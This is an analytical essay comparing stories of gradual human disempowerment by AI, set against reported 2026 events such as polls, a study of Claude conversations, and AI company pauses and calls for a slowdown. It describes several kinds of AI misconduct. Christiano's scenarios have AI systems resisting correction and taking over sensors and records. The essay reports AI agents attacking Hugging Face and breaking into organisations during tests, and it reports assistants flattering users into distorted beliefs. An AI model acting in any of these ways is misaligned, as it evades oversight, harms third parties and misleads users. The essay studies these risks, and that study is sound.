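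Christiano expected a smaller gap between the two kinds of feedback. He thought developers would look for training methods that also did well on the slow, careful checks, and might need only a little extra data. A system could then do well on both and still not do what people wanted. If the critic is right, slow, careful studies could reveal the decline in time, but the two did not settle the question.

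### What the argument needs

Applying the information test and the single-owner test gives different answers for each story, in the period when people could still have changed course.

| Story | Would accurate information have led to a remedy? | Would a single owner have acted on what people knew? |
|---|---|---|
| Part I | Probably, if it included a reliable measure of what people want | Possibly |
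| Part II | Probably, if it revealed how large the risk was | Possibly |
| The 2021 story | Possibly | Probably |

Suppose one authority governed the world in Part I, with the same information that people had. It could slow down without falling behind anyone, and a cautious authority might. But it would also see growing wealth, fewer reported crimes and experts who disagreed about whether anything was wrong, so it might well carry on. Part I could therefore happen even without a failure to coordinate.

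Suppose that people could easily and reliably measure how much crime their police really prevented, and could measure other institutions similarly. The city could train its AI system to improve the true figure, and voters could judge the police chief by it. Some companies would still harm people for profit, as mining companies did in Montana, but the main mechanism in Part I would no longer operate. The outcome in Part I therefore requires a failure to perceive, while competition between states makes that outcome more likely and harder to stop.

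Many people in Part I already suspect that something is wrong, but they lack a way to tell which institutions are still doing what people want. General warnings would therefore not correct this failure.

Coordination matters more in the 2021 story, because people are frightened while they can still shut the systems down. Accurate information might have been enough if it had convinced the United States and China that carrying on would ruin both, though each would still have needed some assurance that the other would stop. Even with an agreement, they would have needed a way to check what their AI systems were doing before they could safely start again.

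## Which failure does the gradual disempowerment argument describe?

In Christiano's stories, AI systems pursue something other than what people want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose control of their societies even if no AI system tries to take over and each one follows its instructions. People would gradually lose influence as machines replaced them in work, government and culture.

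### Institutions that no longer need people

The argument starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, which limits how badly they can treat people. A café sells coffee to customers who have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their labour. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century.

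Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence probably protects people more than their deliberate choices do. It is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

AI could end the economy's dependence on human workers. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to others. If AI systems can do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply, there may be few other tasks to move to. People would then lose their wages, and with them most of their power as consumers.

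The paper compares AI's effect on governments to that of oil revenue in rentier states, which live largely on such income instead of taxing their citizens. Citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Taxes on AI profits could have the same effect.

Suppose a government spends 10 coins a year on a citizen's education and later collects an extra 15 coins in tax because she is more productive. A ruler who cares only about revenue will pay for the school. If AI does most of the work and her education brings in only 2 coins, the same ruler saves 8 coins by closing the school.

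Oil states still need people to run their ministries and staff their police, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could replace these people too, so the loss of influence could go further than it has in any oil state. But Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy. A state that no longer needs its citizens' taxes may still serve them if its institutions were strong beforehand, although AI might be different, since oil never replaced most Norwegian workers.

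Competition then pushes companies and countries to rely less on people. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will be slower than its rivals, and a country that relies on human soldiers and officials may fall behind one that doesn't. People may also stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which leaves fewer skilled people and makes the machines more necessary. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that this could happen even if everyone loved humans and wanted to empower them. Once machines perform surgery more safely than people, letting a human surgeon operate would seem as irresponsible as letting a child do it.

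Finally, losses in one area cause losses in others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did. Culture might also offer less protection. In the past, an ideology that badly harmed its followers tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading one without human followers.

Even a sensible remedy can move the problem elsewhere. Taxing AI companies to pay every citizen an income, for example, would replace lost wages but leave citizens dependent on a government that no longer needs them.

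### Would people notice and stop it?

Kulveit and colleagues asked whether people would notice gradual disempowerment and coordinate to stop it, and answered "Not necessarily". Their first reason was that pressures on each societal system spread to the others. For example, people might try to protect their jobs through the state while companies used their growing wealth to influence the same state. This is a failure to act, and it could happen even if everyone understood the problem.

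The paper's discussion of remedies also concerns coordination. Limits on AI usually mean giving up something valuable, and the more valuable it is, the harder companies will try to get around the limits. If only some countries adopt them, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence. The paper therefore treats such limits mainly as stopgaps and says their success depends on international coordination.

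Other passages describe failures to perceive. For example, the paper warns that prosperity could hide people's loss of influence. Suppose people at first direct all of an economy worth 100 coins. The economy grows by 10 per cent a year, but the part people direct grows by only 3 per cent, because AI systems decide how to use the rest.

| Year | Whole economy | Part that people direct | People's share |
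|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 10 | 259 | 134 | 52% |
| 20 | 673 | 181 | 27% |
| 30 | 1,745 | 243 | 14% |

After 30 years, people are more than twice as rich but control only a seventh of the economy. A government that published just growth and income figures would report only good news. Wages could also mislead people. In a simplified model in the paper, they rise during the early years of automation, then collapse before machines can do everything. Anyone watching wages for a warning would see them rising shortly before the collapse, much as the managers of northern cod saw good catch rates.

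People with a smaller share of a larger economy are not necessarily worse off, but they may later be unable to protect what they have. Duvenaud expects that there could be a long comfortable period, and that trouble would start when the machine economy grew large enough to compete with people for land or energy.

People may also have nothing to compare their situation with. Kulveit and colleagues note that no outside standard exists for how well a whole society serves its members, and they expect harms that are hard to recognise in advance. They propose new measurements, such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the complexity of legislation. Such measurements would be the right remedy for a failure to perceive.

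A third group of passages concerns people's capacity to resist. A strike has less force when machines can do the work. AI surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it starts, and AI-written laws could become too complicated for people to challenge. Once these changes go far enough, people might fully understand their position and still be unable to improve it.

The information test and the single-owner test suggest that coordination is the main obstacle while people can still act. A company board that read the paper and believed all of it would still lose business if it alone kept its human managers. Voters could respond more effectively, because a government can restrain all the companies in its territory, but it would still face competition from abroad. Accurate information might therefore produce some restraint, but not enough.

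A single authority over all companies and states might choose not to slow the process, since it would see the same prosperity as everyone else, but it could do so without falling behind anyone. The paper therefore describes mainly a failure to coordinate. Poor perception delays the response, and the loss of capacity makes the failure permanent.

A world government would not necessarily be a safe remedy, because if it ran on AI, it would need its citizens no more than a national government running on AI would. Duvenaud thought that the only stable good outcomes probably involve strong global coordination, but he found the idea frightening because a mistake could be permanent.

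### Companies that need only one another

Andrew Critch told a related story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Software companies develop an assistant that recommends business decisions, and managers find that it can do almost their whole job. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated ones trade increasingly with one another, until together they can mine, build and manufacture without outside help. Critch calls this network the production web. It sells people cheap goods for years, but eventually uses up or destroys things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

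Critch told several versions of the story. In one, managers lose their jobs first, and in another, engineers do, but competitive pressure leads to the same end. He compared the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up. Correcting or closing a single company would likewise make little difference.

Two of his versions differ in how much the authorities can find out. In the first, the companies abandon ordinary money for digital currencies, leaving auditors with almost no paper trail. In the second, automated banks keep up with the companies, and regulators demand detailed reports on what they spend and why. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies and their economies boom, so the stricter countries must relax theirs too or fall behind. When people ask for a shutdown, governments find that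 they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

Better reporting does not save the second world, as we would expect if the main failure is coordination. In both versions, though, people become certain of the danger only when they can no longer stop the companies. Earlier certainty might have helped, at least if several governments had reached it at once. In Critch and Stuart Russell's 2023 retelling, which Kulveit and colleagues quote, people could not agree when to slow down or by how much, and the remedy includes both regulatory foresight and coordination.

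One reader asked Critch why an AI chief executive that served its shareholders would not explain the problem to the company's board. Critch replied that the board would already have told the AI to consult it less often, because the meetings were slowing the company down. The AI might warn that its decisions would then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board would tell it to go ahead. Each board would wish that all the companies could slow down, but the boards would fail to reach an agreement. Like the villagers who would not pay for a survey of their well, the boards would lose sight of the problem because they had failed to coordinate.

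Critch also worried that small errors could compound. If a company's AI made a million decisions, each preserving 99.99 per cent of what people valued, almost none of it might in principle remain, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The calculation assumes that every error builds on the one before and that nobody corrects any of them, so it shows only that "nearly right" may not be good enough when people stop checking.

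### A frog, a world war and a comparison

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh offers another gradual account, the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken a society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) summarises these harms as including manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of people's rights.

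Kasirzadeh uses the image of the boiling frog, which in the fable stays in the pot because the water warms too slowly to alarm it. This suggests a failure to perceive, although people would notice many of the separate harms, such as a cyberattack or a lost job. They would most likely miss how much the harms together had weakened society. Because the frog is alone in the pot, the image leaves out the possibility that everyone notices the decline but can't agree to stop it.

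Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that coordination may fail even when "everyone can see that something bad is likely to happen". His examples were the approach of the First World War and the way companies grow more bureaucratic as they age. The war is an uncertain precedent, because historians still dispute how clearly the leaders of 1914 foresaw it. Companies are a better example of a familiar decline, but a bureaucratic company can go bankrupt and a newer one can take its place.

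He thought perception still mattered. He called good advice from AI systems the biggest reason for hope, since they might foresee trouble and help people agree on a response. But a government has little reason to give its citizens an AI that would help them organise against it. He thought officials might keep the best systems for themselves and leave everyone else with restricted versions.

Duvenaud also said that people have a great deal of influence now but coordinate poorly. AI may make agreements easier to reach and enforce, but it may also reduce human influence. If people lose their influence before they coordinate better, AI systems may coordinate without them.

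The stories combine the failures in different ways:

| Story | Do people fail to perceive the decline? | Do people fail to coordinate? | How do people lose the capacity to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, Part I | Yes. They sense a problem but cannot identify it | Partly. A country that slows down falls behind | AI systems resist large-scale correction |
| Christiano, Part II | Partly. They do not know how large the risk is | Not central | Many systems fail at once |
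| Christiano, 2021 | Yes. They cannot tell real warnings from false ones | Yes. No country will stop alone | AI systems take over the sensors and records |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Partly. Prosperity hides lost influence | Yes. This is the main obstacle | Work, votes and protests lose their force |
| Critch's production web | Partly. Certainty comes too late | Yes. This is the main obstacle | People depend on companies they cannot shut down |
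| Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk | Probably. They miss the combined effect | Possibly | A triggering event causes collapse |
| Duvenaud's interview | Not necessarily | Yes | Human influence runs out before agreement |

In every row, people lose the capacity to act, so we cannot tell from the endings which failure came first. Clarke's mechanisms for Part I, from short-term incentives to lost skills, also fit several of the other stories.

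### Would everyone lose power?

Tom Davidson, who has studied how people could use AI to stage a coup, doubts that gradual disempowerment is a separate danger. In rough notes on the paper, he argued that its most convincing versions either rely on AI systems that don't do what people want or end with a small group of people holding power over everyone else.

Davidson reasoned that if machines do all the work, the profits go to their human owners. If AI systems earned wages of their own, governments could tax them heavily and give the money to people. Humans with money would still decide which films, ideas and companions sold. Ordinary citizens might well lose control over the state, but its leaders would keep it. Davidson could not see why the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would compete until they lost control themselves, especially with truthful AI advisers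 to warn them.

He guessed that a world in which AI does what people want and everyone still loses power was about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If he is right about concentration, most people would still suffer a failure to coordinate in the broad sense. Like other insulated elites, the few who gained would have no reason to stop, so telling them what everyone else was losing would change little.

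His doubt about competition depends on the leaders facing the same choice repeatedly, which he thought was likely. Anyone who broke an agreement could then expect the others to retaliate. Suppose two rival states each gain 5 coins a year if both hold back and 2 if neither does. If one state breaks the agreement, it gains 9 that year and the other gets nothing, and neither ever holds back again.

| Chance each year that the rivalry continues | Average total from holding back | Average total from breaking the agreement |
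|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25 | 17 |
| 40% | 8.3 | 10.3 |

A state does better by keeping the agreement when the rivalry is likely to continue, but by breaking it when the rivalry is likely to end soon. A state might therefore break the agreement if it thought that a lead in AI would let it dominate its rival permanently, because the rival would have no later chance to retaliate. The example also assumes that each state can see what the other is doing. Davidson himself raised the possibility that one country's AI could not check another's without access that neither government would allow.

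Duvenaud questioned whether ownership would protect people. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, yet most of the new wealth went to others. He thought human owners who neither understood nor ran the machine economy would be in a similarly weak position, and that AI systems might eventually gain property rights. But he admitted he had no decisive argument that humans would fail to keep even a small income. The aristocrats stayed rich by most people's standards, so their example does not show this, and a small share of an enormous economy might be plenty.

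Davidson also tried to construct the strongest version of the argument he was criticising. In it, about 20 AI companies and several rival groups of countries compete. People adopt beliefs that excuse what they are already doing, for example that it is fine for AI systems to use resources for their own ends, or that events 20 years away don't matter. They prefer AI systems that flatter them. A minority still want truthful ones, but others treat their warnings as personal attacks. Hundreds of officials and executives would have to agree on a halt, and they never do.

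Davidson found this story coherent and more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely. Its characters fail to coordinate, but they also avoid learning things that would make them uncomfortable, like the people Bazerman described who notice part of a problem and don't look further. This suggests that a story about competition alone would not persuade Davidson, and that the people in charge would also have to misjudge where competition was leading.

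Davidson also thought much of the work could wait, because a gradual problem gives people years to study it and respond, perhaps with the help of better AI. That is reasonable if clear signs appear while people still have influence. But if wages rise until shortly before they collapse, or if governments have already automated their police by the time the public becomes alarmed, waiting could leave the response too late to work.

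### Would people put up with it?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička raises a different objection, that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers while technology changes society around them. He concentrates on Kasirzadeh's account and *Gradual Disempowerment*, which he says both include plenty of feedback that makes the danger worse and almost none that would hold it back.

Jedlička argues that people act on their interpretation of what is happening to them, whether or not it is correct. A rumour that a bank is failing can cause a panic that makes it fail. Conversely, if enough people expect AI to take away their livelihoods, they may organise and prevent it. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which expectations about advanced AI cause enough upheaval to redirect its development, possibly before the technology arrives.

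His historical examples include the Luddites, who were English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He expects AI to create opposing groups in a similar way. Workers and investors who depend on the AI industry would defend it, while those who had lost jobs or independence would fight it.

The criticism is partly fair. *Gradual Disempowerment* says little about how movements form, what they might win or how a conflict could change the course of AI. But it does describe resistance, with people using governments and public opinion to protect human influence, and companies pushing back. It also discusses protest and revolution, though mainly to explain why AI might make both ineffective.

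In an interview that its host, Rob Wiblin, dates to 21 August 2025, before Jedlička's 2026 critique, Duvenaud described a more turbulent scenario than the one Jedlička attacks. He imagined that unemployed citizens living on a state income might become full-time activists, since politics would be their only way to get more money. This would give governments a stronger motive to reduce their citizens' power. He also thought that a gradual loss of influence would probably end in something quicker, such as a coup.

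Jedlička's objection is strongest against a story in which people never notice anything. Workers who lose their jobs will notice, and some will blame AI. But they may notice only some of their losses. A movement could campaign for a guaranteed income, win it and disband, leaving its members dependent on a state that no longer needs them. The objection also doesn't rule out Christiano's populist movements, which know that something is wrong but demand the wrong changes. A story based on failed perception therefore has to explain why people would keep misunderstanding the problem through years of open argument about it.

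Less needs explaining if the failure is one of coordination. Duvenaud's version is compatible with everyone seeing the danger, so pointing out that people will think about their situation does not refute it. Mobilisation is a more serious challenge because an organised movement is itself a form of coordination. A party that won an election on the issue could impose rules on every company in the country at once, so no company would lose to a domestic rival by obeying.

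Competition between countries would remain. Jedlička expects the United States, China and the European Union to handle AI differently, and argues from this against a uniform global decline. People might indeed keep their influence in some places and lose it in others. But differences between countries also make joint restraint harder. If one country limits AI and another doesn't, the first faces the same choice as the stricter countries in Critch's story.

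The timing of resistance also matters. Jedlička allows that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. This would fit Kuran's account of 1989, in which people hid their discontent until others began to complain. A general strike could stop most of today's economy, but it would be much weaker if people did only a tenth of the work, unless that tenth included jobs the machines depended on. Jedlička also warns that a failed uprising can strengthen those already in power.

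The coordination explanation holds up better against his objection, but it depends on two assumptions that nobody has established. One is that replacing people would bring such a large advantage that a country that held back would suffer. The other is that movements in rival countries would not bring their governments to an agreement in time. Jedlička's precedents don't settle either question, and he offers them only as aids to thinking. The Luddites understood that the machines threatened their living and organised against them while employers still needed workers, but the British government sent in soldiers and the machines spread.

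## What do events so far show about noticing and acting on AI-driven change?

Stories of gradual disempowerment are mostly forecasts, but 2026 provided some evidence of how people respond to AI. Most of it concerns fast AI development and sudden accidents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that in July about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Much less of the evidence concerns people slowly losing influence over their work, their governments or their own decisions. People might respond well to an attack but badly to a slow loss of influence, because the loss may not have a specific date or victim as an attack does.

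### How worried are people about AI?

Between 22 and 28 June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. The margin of error was 1.8 percentage points. Pew has asked the same question since 2021.

| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
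|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Pew Research Center's surveys show that Americans have become more worried about AI, but almost all of the increase came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT was new. Since then the share who are more concerned than excited has hardly changed, although AI has become far more capable. This may be partly because the question measures the balance of people's feelings, not their strength. Someone who was slightly worried in 2023 and is badly frightened now would give the same answer both times. Pew also found that worry about job losses had risen and that young adults' concern had continued to grow.

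The 2026 survey ended about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so it can't show whether that summer's accidents alarmed people. It also doesn't show that people have noticed a slow loss of influence, since someone worried about fake videos gives the same answer as someone who thinks voters are losing power. The results are compatible with Christiano's prediction that people would vaguely sense that something was wrong, but we would expect the same results if people simply disliked a new technology.

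### What did 1.5 million conversations contain?

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for something closer to a slow loss of influence, but in individuals rather than whole societies. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and two of their co-authors had also co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from between 12 and 19 December 2025.

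They counted a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person believed false things about it, made value judgements that were not really their own, or acted against their own values. They gave the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest was only scrubland, or pressure her into caring less about it than she otherwise would. It might also misstate her position in a public comment she asked it to write.

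The team mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because it is seldom possible to tell from a transcript what someone truly values or does next. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model then rated each of the three problems in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale. The filter also removed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

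About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) had severe potential to distort someone's view of reality. Sharma and colleagues calculated that, at that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. The other two severe problems were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. In some of the relationship conversations, Claude wrote out full romantic messages for users to send and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. Claude distorted people's view of reality mainly by agreeing emphatically with what they already believed, and less often by making things up.

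Clear signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, people appeared to have adopted a distorted view of reality, and in 0.018 per cent they appeared to have acted against their values. Some regretted sending messages that Claude had written and made comments such as "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because people who regret taking an assistant's advice don't always return to say so.

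The team also found that, among conversations users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. If people tend to like conversations that might harm them, a company that judges its assistant by user approval could mistake harm for success. But Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have a lasting wish to defer to an assistant, in which case their approval is not a mistake.

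In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May. This might be the beginning of a slow decline in people's independence, or it might reflect a change in who chose to give feedback. The team did not identify a cause.

None of this establishes that people are losing influence over society. Someone who follows an AI's bad advice about a relationship still has her vote and her wages, and a friend might have given her equally bad advice. Sharma and colleagues suggest, but did not test, one way such cases could be connected to a wider loss of influence. People working with AI may outcompete people working alone, and if their joint work reflects human values less well, more of the economy and culture would gradually reflect those values less well too.

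### Young workers and automated research

Employment is more central to the gradual disempowerment argument, because people who lose their wages also lose much of their power. In an August 2026 update to their research, the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement of workers, but they did find that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

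Remote work might explain some of this gap. People can do many of the exposed jobs, such as programming, from home, and employers may hire fewer beginners for them because beginners are harder to train remotely. Researchers could separate the explanations by comparing exposed jobs that people do at home with those they do on site. If the gap appeared only in the jobs done at home, AI would be an unlikely cause.

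Until researchers settle this, the gap is at most tentative evidence of a slow loss. Cod scientists faced similar uncertainty in 1985, when either fishing or cold water could explain a poor survey. Everyone may see that fewer young people are finding certain jobs and still not know what to do, since limits on AI would not help if remote work were the cause.

AI companies also measure how much of their own research AI does. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. This is mainly evidence of how fast AI is developing, but it is also close to one of the measures that Kulveit and colleagues proposed for detecting gradual disempowerment: the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. However, Anthropic was measuring itself and used its own models to make the ratings.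 There is no comparable figure for the share of decisions that AI makes in banks, ministries or newspapers.

### From a dropped promise to a call for limits

Almost all recorded attempts to act together concern fast AI development and accidents. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

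In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They thought that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They also called this a coordination problem, writing that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not ask for the slowdown itself.

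One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, said the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Chwe argued that public ceremonies also create common knowledge.

Two companies then stopped some work without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks, after finding that its agents had probably carried out the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. It halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

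These pauses are evidence against the simple view that competition prevents any company from stopping alone. But a company whose agents have just attacked another business has its own reasons to stop, including lawsuits and the risk that its agents will do it again. A short pause to fix the problem may hurt it less than carrying on. It would have less reason to stop if the harm fell on society as a whole and nobody could trace it to one company.

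On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) summarises his two reasons, which were that AI was increasingly helping to build better AI and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed three steps:

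1. Companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees.
2. Companies in democracies coordinate their pace.
3. Governments seek international agreements, including with authoritarian countries.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

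Governments were less receptive. The newsletter writer Alberto Romero recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect American dominance. Each government thus had a reason not to slow down, because it suspected that restraint would help the other.

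In late September, the United States and China announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the dialogue's first deadline as November. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord was voluntary and unenforceable in court.

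### What followed in the autumn

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards the US Treasury secretary said the two had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included that commitment. At the summit, Trump said the United States opposed any global regulation that would "control or stifle" AI.

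Before the meeting, a stronger agreement seemed unlikely. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned from voluntary steps to legislation. It proposed risk assessments, independent testing that could block unsafe models, evaluators inside the companies, and safety standards that companies must meet before training or releasing more capable models. It also proposed a speed limit, under which a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build a better one. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes Amodei comparing this wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

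If a company needed four months to build each model with the previous one's help, the wait would lengthen the cycle to six or seven months. The effect would be smaller if researchers made progress by other means while they waited. Anthropic said it would adopt a 14-day wait as an experiment, which would lengthen the same cycle by about 12 per cent.

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control. But an Axios article, republished as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), reported on 2 December that eleven weeks of such appeals had produced no new laws and no real enforcement.

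American states had acted earlier. California passed SB 53, a law on advanced AI, in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that states have led AI regulation so far, while politicians in Washington have debated whether to override them. These laws are examples of coordination because they bind competing companies to the same rules, although they do not apply to companies in China.

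The new proposals also met opposition from both sides. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, saying that big companies could afford to comply with rules that start-ups could not. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were meanwhile promoting a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

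### Can anyone check a pause?

In the November essay, Amodei also revealed that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. He considered the delay very substantial because American rivals were rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

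*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter from Tech Trenches, asked how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the pause had happened. Nobody outside had seen the original start date, and Anthropic alone would decide when to resume. The newsletter also pointed out that Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October filing to sell shares to the public. It concluded that the company had probably delayed something, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. But Anthropic had released new products on 9 November, so the delay had not stopped it from selling more capable models.

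Readers on the forum LessWrong had similar doubts. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished training one set of models and moved its computers to the next stage of work. Another replied that a fake pause would be so serious that an employee would probably expose it.

Evaluators with the same access as employees could answer this question, which would give rivals better reason to trust one another's pauses. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access the companies promised. He thinks this is partly because even well-meaning companies have trade secrets to protect. He also doubts that required risk reports would restrain a company determined to get around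 them.

### Did accidents prompt the response?

Some of these steps followed accidents. OpenAI paused training because of the Hugging Face attack, Amodei gave the attack as one of his two reasons for a slowdown, and the United States and China set up their channel specifically for incidents.

Other steps had different causes, at least according to the people who took them. The employees who signed the July statement were worried about automated research, and their joint text does not mention an accident. California passed its law before any of that summer's attacks. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic held back a powerful model called Mythos from February to June, and Amodei said the company probably lost a significant part of its lead as a result. He also said no incident had prompted the six-week delay in the autumn.

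So people can act on a forecast without waiting for a disaster. The accidents probably led to quicker and broader action, but it is hard to be sure because AI was also improving rapidly during the same months. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, was more pessimistic about military AI, telling VOA that fatal mistakes would happen repeatedly "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

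Almost all of this action, whether or not an accident prompted it, was about sudden or fast-moving dangers, such as cyberattacks, stolen models and AI that improves itself. A slow loss of influence would not trigger most of the new arrangements. The Straits Times quotes one investor asking whether an "incident" on the US-China channel would mean a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash. Nobody would use the channel to report a gradual change, such as companies hiring slightly fewer beginners each year for ten years.

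A few statements from the autumn touch on the slow loss of human influence. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman and Brockman warned that humans might be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. Their warning is close to the argument that people could lose influence even if AI systems did as they were told. It suggests that some people building AI have noticed this possibility, but expect it to come with superintelligence and don't see it as already under way.

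### A failure, or a choice?

The leaders of AI companies have themselves warned that fast AI development is dangerous, and they still say they need rules that bind everyone. Under the information test, this suggests that ignorance is not the main obstacle to action, at least among the companies. But the leaders may not know how large the danger is, and politicians who have heard the warnings may not believe them.

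The LessWrong commenter RogerDearnaley explained why a worried company might carry on. Suppose it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that things will go well if it develops AI quickly, but a 60 per cent chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then make things worse. Suppose also that the chance would be 90 per cent if everyone slowed down. A coordinated slowdown would then be better than carrying on.

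| | Rivals slow down | Rivals carry on |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows down | 90% | 60% |
| The company carries on | 80% | 80% |

This is an assurance problem. If p is the chance that the rivals slow down, slowing down gives a company an average of 90p + 60(1 − p), which exceeds the 80 from racing only when p is more than two-thirds. A single owner of all the companies would slow down, because 90 is more than 80, so on these figures the continued race is a failure to coordinate.

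The diagnosis depends heavily on the invented figure of 90 per cent. If a general slowdown raised the chance of a good outcome only from 80 to 81 per cent, and delayed cures for serious diseases by several years, even a single owner might reasonably carry on. He would have understood the risk and accepted it, like the owner of a slow-growing fish stock who sells it all, so neither a failure to perceive nor a failure to coordinate would explain the race.

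Amodei's position combines both explanations. He wrote on X that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, which implies that a general slowdown would be worthwhile. But he called a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on what others do, and it would disappear if everybody paused.

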